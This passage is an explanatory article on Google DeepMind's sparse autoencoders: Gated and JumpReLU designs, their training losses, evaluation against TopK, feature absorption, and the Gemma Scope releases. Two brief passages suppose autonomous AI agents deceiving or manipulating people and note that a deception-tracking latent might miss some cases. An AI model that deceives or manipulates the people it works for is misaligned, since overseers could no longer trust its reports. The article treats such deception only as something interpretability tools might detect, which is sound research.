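# Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders: Gated SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Gemma Scope

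## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did the team want to improve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or the name of a city. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs.

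Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published two improved SAE designs in 2024, Gated SAEs in April and JumpReLU SAEs in July. On 31 July it also released hundreds of trained SAEs as Gemma Scope. The team announced in March 2025 that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but it still released a larger suite, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

### Neurons and superposition

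A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long vectors of numbers for each token. The vector at a given place in the network is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately through thousands of hidden units called neurons.

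*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) starts from the difficulty that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to interpret an MLP in the natural way, one neuron at a time, because the texts that make a neuron fire often seem to have nothing in common.

The leading explanation at the time was the superposition hypothesis. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents meaningful concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its activations. Anthropic's researchers set out that hypothesis in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The superposition hypothesis adds that an activation of n numbers can represent far more than n features. This is possible because the directions need not be perpendicular and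 only a few features are present on any one token, so they seldom interfere with each other.

For example, an activation of two numbers could represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. This error arises because three directions in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular, but it stays small on average if the features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlaps are smaller. Because the three features in the example share two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

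Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes. For example, a network could give each feature its own perpendicular direction, but those directions might not line up with the neurons.

### The standard design

If the hypothesis is right, researchers could try to recover the features by looking for a large dictionary of directions from which a handful at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. Anthropic's team did this in 2023 with an SAE trained on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the learned units were more monosemantic, that is, closer to one meaning each, than the neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues borrowed heavily from that design for the baseline they set out to beat. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

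f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder subtracts a fixed centre point, b_dec, and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each of M directions, with M much larger than n. Each row produces a score for how well the activation matches it. The encoder adds the offsets b_enc to these scores, and ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The result is f(x), a list of M numbers, most of them zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder multiplies each number by the corresponding column of W_dec, sums the results and adds b_dec back to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

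A latent is a column of W_dec together with its value in f(x), and M is the SAE's width. The method papers of 2024 mostly call a latent a "feature". In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) switched to "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the concepts that the language model itself may represent. The distinction matters because nobody supplies labels during training, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a latent fires and guess what it stands for.

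Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latent values, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. If λ is zero, an SAE has more than enough directions to copy its input through a dense mixture that explains nothing. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when every latent is off. Values in between trade accurate reconstruction against sparsity, and a better SAE design gives a closer reconstruction for the same number of active latents.

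The aim is to have few active latents, but their number does not change when a value moves slightly, so it gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no slope to follow. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values, does have a slope and serves as a stand-in. The team holds each decoder column at length 1, because otherwise halving every latent value and doubling the length of every column would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction.

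### How researchers score an SAE

Evaluation doesn't require a gradient, so the team measures sparsity directly with L0, the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser representation.

For faithfulness, the researchers splice the SAE into the language model, so that later layers receive x̂ instead of x, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The plain rise in prediction error is the delta LM loss. The Gated SAE paper used a rescaled version, loss recovered, which compares that rise with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

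loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

A perfect SAE scores 100% on loss recovered, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Because outputting zeros raises the loss so much, an SAE can score well and still do serious damage. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 12.0, and the SAE raises it to 2.5. Loss recovered is then 95%, but the delta LM loss of 0.5 may be a severe loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated from scaling curves that inserting one state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream usually left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In the replies, Leo Gao called the zero baseline misleading, and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind papers, wrote that he typically used the change in loss. A month later,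 Lieberum and colleagues made delta LM loss their main measure.

Delta LM loss is also hard to compare between SAEs from different places in a network. A single MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in reconstructing its output may barely affect the later layers. A small error in reconstructing the residual stream itself can raise the loss substantially, because all earlier layers affect all later ones through it.

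None of these numbers measures whether a latent means anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call them imperfect proxies and also had people rate latents.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty does its job of switching latents off, but it also taxes the ones that ought to be on. The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent, whose direction is already correct and whose true value is 1. Write f for the value the SAE assigns. The loss is

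(1 − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative, −2(1 − f) + λ, to zero gives f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at f = ½. The loss there is ¼ + ½ = ¾, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 at f = 1, where the reconstruction is perfect. The SAE therefore minimizes its loss by outputting half the true value.

This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. If the true value is a, the same calculation gives a − λ/2, so in this simple case the penalty reduces every value by the same amount. At λ = 1, a latent with a true value of 10 loses 5%, one with a true value of 1 loses half, and one below ½ becomes zero. Lowering λ reduces the bias but also lets more latents fire. Shrinkage doesn't necessarily make the result sparser, since in the example one latent is active whether its value is 1 or ½.

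### What the team was after in 2024

Shrinkage was one of several things the team wanted to work on. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them. The team presented the results as tentative, like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and expected to be wrong about some of them.

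In one experiment in the update, the team took trained SAEs, discarded the encoder, kept the decoder's dictionary of directions, and recomputed the latent values for each input with a sparse approximation algorithm. Dictionaries from SAEs with a high L0 were better than those from SAEs with a low L0, even when the algorithm could use only a few directions at a time. So strong pressure towards sparsity seemed to harm the directions an SAE learned, and better estimates of the latent values alone would not fix that.

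The team said progress on such questions was slow because experiments on language models take a long time and there is no ground truth, meaning a list of the features a model really has, against which to check an SAE. It tried using simpler networks instead, but one kind was hard to compress into a useful test case, and another was too simple for the team to learn much from it about language models. In the update, the team also announced a forthcoming paper on a new architecture, the Gated SAE, which it described as a "moderate" improvement.

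In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that SAEs, if they worked, could help with uses such as detecting and fixing hallucinations, explaining and debugging unexpected behaviour, and preventing deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents. They also called SAEs an immature technique and said that many open problems stood in the way of these uses.

### Are neurons readable after all?

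In the autumn of 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the premise of this programme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, some of which he had helped to find. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job.

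That figure is uncertain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. Nanda, in the same news summary, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

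*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models had to keep if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many neurons, even if each had a clean label.

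Some tasks may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a neuron that fires in many contexts may still do one thing in each.

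The closest available comparison between single neurons and learned latents uses transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders, including some from Google DeepMind, and found that many of their latents were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies accounted for over half of all latent activity. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over their wider range, and they missed fine detail. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent fired on its phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. This suggests that transcoders capture some things single neurons don't, but fewer than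 their number of latents implies, since many latents nearly duplicate neurons.

All of this concerns MLP neurons, but many SAEs work on the residual stream, which has no neurons to study instead. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, because the need for compression is much greater. If she is right, residual-stream SAEs can be useful even if MLP neurons are clean.

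Rajamanoharan and colleagues had given a more general defence of SAEs in a footnote to the 2024 Gated SAE paper. They wrote that the value of the work does not depend on superposition being true, because a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be a useful basis in its own right, even if it missed part of the model's computation. That seems correct, but if neurons are already mostly readable, an SAE on an MLP has to improve on them in some way to justify the extra training. Almost any readable substitute would be welcome if they were unreadable.

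The footnote also leaves the assumption of linearity in place. According to the paper's limitations section, SAEs build in this assumption and could lead researchers to wrong conclusions if it fails. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The same direction can therefore have different effects at different strengths, whereas an SAE treats a larger latent value as more of the same thing. Hewitt searched for this vector deliberately, so the result does not show that a model's ordinary features behave this way.

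## How do Gated and JumpReLU SAEs work, and what did they gain?

The encoder of a standard SAE decides which latents are active and estimates how large each active one is. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, but the L1 penalty affects both, which causes shrinkage. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, which Google DeepMind's team published in 2024, separate the two tasks in different ways.

### The gated encoder

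In a Gated SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the encoder two paths:

f̃(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 for each latent whose gate score is above zero and 0 for the rest. The second is an ordinary ReLU encoder that estimates each latent's size. Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a latent whose gate is 0 has the value zero, however large its estimated size.

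Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger. To avoid this, the team made both paths use the same directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a positive number, exp(r_mag), which the SAE learns separately for each latent. The gate then adds only two parameters per latent.

Sharing the weights also makes the encoder much simpler than it looks. For a single latent, write ρ for exp(r_mag) and u for w_gate·(x − b_dec), so that the magnitude path computes z = ρu + b_mag. The gate is open when u > −b_gate, and multiplying both sides by ρ and adding b_mag gives

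z > b_mag − ρ·b_gate = θ

A Gated SAE with shared weights is therefore a single linear encoder followed by a ReLU with a jump. Its output is zero up to θ and z above it. (If θ is negative, this is just the ordinary ReLU.)

### Training the gate

The obvious way to train this encoder would be to keep the reconstruction error and apply the L1 penalty to the gate's output. That fails because the gate is a step function and, like L0, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The team used a loss with three terms instead:

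L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

Here π_gate(x) denotes the gate scores before the step function. The first term is the usual reconstruction error, which trains the size estimates and the decoder. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate scores, which have a slope, unlike the step function's output. On its own, that penalty would push the gate to switch every latent off. The third term prevents this by penalizing the reconstruction error when the decoder uses the positive gate scores directly as latent values.

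The last two terms in effect train the gate as if it were the encoder of a standard SAE. Sam Marks questioned the third term in a comment on the team's announcement of the paper. He was not fully satisfied with this explanation, because nobody wants the gate scores to reconstruct anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that standard training was already known to teach an encoder reasonably well which latents are on, and that better auxiliary tasks might exist.

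The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can't change the decoder's weights. The L1 penalty shrinks the gate scores, and a decoder that learned from them would adapt to the shrunken values. In the same discussion, the team described the gate scores as "tainted" by L1 and said it wanted to use them only to decide whether each latent is on or off. Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the compute of a training step. Total training time usually rises by less, because much of it is spent generating or loading the language model's activations.

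### What the gate gained

Gated SAEs use more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents to compensate, in most cases about 197,000 compared with 131,000. They tested both kinds on the one-layer model GELU-1L, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they covered MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity at every site in Pythia, and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma. At many sites, they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

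The residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B is a typical case. The model's normal loss was 2.54. A baseline SAE with an L0 of 27.8 raised it to 3.03, and a Gated SAE reached the same loss with an L0 of 12.3. At an L0 of 28.0, a Gated SAE raised the loss to 2.79, about half the baseline's increase.

Some of the other gaps probably overstate the new design's advantage. At layer 6, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 nearly matched a baseline with an L0 of 25.4, but only 39% of that baseline's latents ever fired, against 98% of the Gated SAE's. A bad baseline run may account for much of that difference. The team also conceded that baselines tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction, and that pruning that takes little compute might close part of the gap after training. OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found some support for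 this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Training a standard SAE with a weak L1 penalty and adding a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a strong penalty.

Gated SAEs fixed shrinkage. The team measured shrinkage with γ, the number the reconstructions must be divided by to minimize their error. A γ of 0.8 means the reconstructions are 20% too small. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the baselines with most of their latents alive, and close to 1 for the Gated SAEs.

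Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAEs' gain. In a test on GELU-1L, the team took trained baseline SAEs, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage and improved fidelity a little, but the SAEs still performed much worse than Gated SAEs. The rest of the gain must come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both.

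The advantage of Gated SAEs seems to come more from the encoder than from the dictionary. When the team replaced both the Gated and baseline encoders with gradient pursuit, an existing sparse approximation algorithm, the Gated dictionaries had only a small advantage, and the best baseline dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one.

The team also changed parts of the design one at a time. Unfreezing the decoder in the third term made the results worse, which supports the idea that the L1 penalty should affect as little of the SAE as possible. Removing r_mag made them slightly worse. Giving the two paths separate matrices instead of shared weights brought no benefit and may have done slight harm.

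These results don't show whether Gated latents are easier to understand, so the team also ran a study with human raters. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which kind of SAE each latent came from. They judged whether each latent was interpretable, answering "Yes" (2 points), "Maybe" (1) or "No" (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = .060. The team concluded that the two kinds were comparable and that it couldn't say whether Gated latents were better.

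The advantage was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40 points, and absent for the residual stream. The team split the data several ways after the main test, so the MLP result is best treated as tentative. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, adds that all the raters were authors or colleagues who had worked with SAE latents before. Less experienced readers might find fewer latents interpretable.

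### JumpReLU SAEs

If a Gated SAE amounts to a ReLU with a jump, it should be possible to drop the gate and learn the threshold directly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, did this in July. Their encoder has one path and applies the function

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z·H(z − θ)

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own positive threshold θ.

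Suppose that a latent's pre-activation, its score before this function, is 1.0 when a feature is present. When the feature is absent the pre-activation is 0.2, because the directions of other features overlap with it slightly. Three encoders would give these values:

| Encoder | Feature absent | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

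With a plain ReLU, a latent can activate when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias prevents this but makes the latent too small when the feature is present. For example, lowering it by 0.3 turns a true value of 1.0 into 0.7 and a true value of 2.0 into 1.7. Rescaling the output doesn't really help, since multiplying by 1/0.7 restores the 1.0 but turns the 2.0 into about 2.4. JumpReLU instead uses a threshold, which sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

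The loss is also simpler than for Gated SAEs:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The second term charges λ for each active latent, whatever its size, so the SAE gains nothing by making an active latent smaller.

### How the threshold learns

Like the gate, the new loss gives the threshold θ no gradient on a single input. Moving θ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the loss only if the pre-activation lies between those two values.

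Over a large dataset, though, a few pre-activations will lie between 0.30 and 0.31, and raising the threshold switches the latent off on those inputs. The average loss changes smoothly, and the team worked out its slope for each latent i:

∂E[L]/∂θ_i = (E[I_i(x) | π_i(x) = θ_i] − λ)·p_i(θ_i)

I_i(x) = 2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂)

Here π_i(x) is the pre-activation, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. I_i(x) is the amount by which the squared error would rise if a latent at its threshold switched off. This is exact only if the reconstruction x̂ includes half of that latent's contribution. Switching the latent off also reduces the penalty by λ.

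If keeping borderline latents active reduces the reconstruction error by less than the sparsity penalty λ on average, the loss slopes downward as the threshold rises, so gradient descent raises the threshold and switches them off. If it reduces the error by more than λ, the threshold falls and more of them stay active. In the simplest case, where the input activation is a multiple of the latent's direction, switching off a latent of value θ adds θ² to the error. The threshold then settles at √λ, which is 0.3 for λ = 0.09. A latent with a true value of 1.0 keeps that value, whereas an L1 penalty of the same strength would reduce it to 0.955.

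The remaining problem is to estimate this slope from a limited batch of inputs, in which no pre-activation is likely to be exactly at the threshold. The team used a kernel density estimate, a standard statistical method that counts observations near a point instead of exactly on it:

(1/Nε) Σ_α {I_i(x_α) − λ}·K((π_i(x_α) − θ_i)/ε)

The sum runs over the N inputs in the batch. In the team's experiments, K was 1 for pre-activations inside a window of width ε around the threshold and 0 for all others, so only inputs inside the window affect the estimate. Each contributes an amount equal to its value to the reconstruction minus λ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes inputs that aren't close to the threshold. A bandwidth ε of 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after the team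 scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Other common choices of K gave similar results.

The training code doesn't need to calculate this formula. It uses a straight-through estimator, an old method for training through steps. The SAE applies the true jump when it computes its output, but when the code computes gradients, it replaces the zero slope with an artificial one that is non-zero only inside the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the estimate above.

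The L0 penalty changes only the thresholds, so the reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder directions. In the Gated SAE, the L1 penalty still influences the encoder directions that the two paths share.

### TopK, the rival design

In June 2024, a month before the JumpReLU paper, Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty in another way. The encoder of their TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Since k fixes the sparsity in advance, the main loss is just the reconstruction error, and nothing shrinks the latent values. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed about as well as Gated and did best overall among the designs they compared.

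OpenAI also trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

TopK forces every token to use exactly k latents, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal, since some tokens may need more than others. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its standard loss doesn't let the researcher set the average (L0) directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback, because reaching a particular L0 takes extensive tuning. The JumpReLU paper also offers a variant of the loss that penalises the squared relative distance from a target L0. In a test at one layer, the resulting SAEs came close to their targets, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

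### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs had consistently lower delta LM loss than Gated SAEs. Their loss was no higher than that of TopK SAEs and often slightly lower.

Five raters then judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, and the three designs had similar scores. With 135 ratings per design, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

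The team also had a language model, Gemini Flash, write explanations of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then use each explanation to predict how strongly the latent fired on each token. Each latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on average, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two designs.

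For comparison, the team scored a JumpReLU SAE with random, untrained weights. It did much worse than the trained SAEs, but its average score was still clearly above zero. A positive score is therefore evidence that an SAE has learned something only to the extent that it exceeds the random SAE's score. The test was also fairly easy, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, with the true values hidden.

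JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs. These latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be less interpretable. They never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE's latents, which is at most 78 out of 131,000. Since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, 78 of them would add at least 7.8 to the L0 of an SAE whose total L0 is below 100.

The team expected that changing the loss could reduce the number of high-frequency latents, and it later introduced a penalty against them. But the team also raised the possibility that Gated SAEs are already close to the best an SAE can do without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's gain in fidelity depends on latents that nobody can interpret.

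In the paper, the team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods. They favoured it partly because it takes less compute, since it needs neither the auxiliary term of a Gated SAE nor the partial sorting that TopK requires. They also warned that it was unclear how well human ratings and prediction scores track an SAE's usefulness for purposes such as tracing a model's computations or controlling its behaviour. The published results came from a single model, although preliminary tests on Pythia models were similar.

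### Did the gains hold up?

The gain over the standard ReLU design reappeared in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B. Conmy and Nanda of the DeepMind team were co-authors. At an L0 below 100, JumpReLU and Gated both gave much more faithful reconstructions than the standard design, which came last. JumpReLU's earlier slight edge over TopK did not reappear, and TopK was ahead. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the newer designs were about equal.

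BatchTopK, which combines the two ideas, performed best at low L0. According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it shares a budget of active latents across a whole batch during training, so that some tokens can use more than others, and switches to a fixed JumpReLU threshold after training. In August 2025, *Sparse but Wrong* described both BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found them roughly equal on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features.

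Karvonen and colleagues' results also supported the team's warning about its measures, since better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail at once, reconstructed activations less faithfully than JumpReLU or Gated SAEs at low L0 but were the best at keeping concepts separate. They also had the best latents on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, despite poor reconstruction. Even the old ReLU design came first on one test, which measures how well a single latent can detect a given concept, though only at an L0 above 200.

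## What did Gemma Scope release, and how good are its SAEs?

By July 2024 Google DeepMind's team was happy with its SAE design, but few people outside the large AI companies could afford to train SAEs on a whole modern model. Most published work on such models covered only the residual stream at a single layer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their largest SAEs on proprietary models that outsiders couldn't study. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google publishes, and released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

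### The first suite

Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Each SAE comes in several versions with different sparsity, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Places in each layer | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | all 26 | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 and 65,000, up to 1 million at a few layers |
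| 9B | all 42 | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000, up to 1 million at a few layers |
| 27B | 3 | residual stream | 131,000 |
| 9B, chat version | 3 | residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |

The team covered every layer of the two smaller models so that researchers could trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a model gets from its input to its output. Researchers can't trace a whole circuit with SAEs from only one layer.

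The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the language model again to regenerate them.

### The team's own evaluation

At the same L0, SAEs on the residual stream had a higher delta LM loss than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs. They left about the same fraction of variance unexplained, so they weren't obviously worse at reconstructing activations. Their delta LM loss was probably higher because later layers depend so heavily on the residual stream.

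The SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team guesses that Europarl was worst because the training text was mostly English, so anyone studying a model's behaviour in other languages should expect larger errors.

Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better at a given L0, but some of their extra latents were just narrower versions of latents in smaller SAEs. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one Gemma Scope latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find and understand.

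SAEs trained on the base model also worked on the chat model. When the team inserted these SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B while it processed its own replies, the loss rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the chat model's activations. The gap between the two sets of SAEs was larger for unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. However, the chat SAEs were a weak baseline because they were trained on ordinary documents in chat formatting, with no real replies.

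### Latents with holes

Chanin and colleagues found a more serious problem than splitting when they tested the 16,000- and 65,000-latent residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the simple task of identifying a word's first letter. One latent at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

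They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors s and t, so that the activation on "short" is s + t. Two latents, one along s and one along t, would reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along s + t also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of only λ. The loss is therefore lower if the "starts with S" latent stays off on "short".

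Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity didn't remove it. This matters most for safety uses. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to fire on some kinds of deception, and you couldn't tell this from the examples on which it does fire.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite, released on 19 December 2025, covers Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters in total. Every layer has SAEs at the same three places as in the first suite, plus transcoders.

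An SAE on an MLP's output shows what the MLP added to the residual stream but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is linear, which makes circuits much easier to trace. The first suite included one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B, and they raised the loss more than MLP SAEs with the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain the difference, but listed a mistake in one of the implementations as a possible reason, among others.

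McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, added a "skip" connection to many of the new transcoders:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The last term captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can represent the rest. Adding this term improved reconstruction at a given L0.

The suite also includes two kinds of model that span several layers, because single-layer SAEs can split one feature among latents at several layers. The suite's crosscoders work on the residual stream at four layers together. Each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. Cross-layer transcoders predict the outputs of all the MLPs together. On a test prompt, they needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on Gemma 3 1B's prediction. Their parameter count grows with the square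 of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models.

### What changed in training

All the SAEs are still JumpReLU SAEs, but the team changed their training in four ways.

The team used a version of the JumpReLU paper's quadratic penalty, which pushes L0 toward a target and avoids the tuning that the standard loss requires. This let the team offer SAEs in the same L0 ranges across the release. One of these is 30 to 60, which Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for most purposes.

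High-frequency latents needed a separate fix. In a post of March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team pointed out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens costs as much as fifty that fire on 1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so that the penalty becomes in effect

λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i/p₀)

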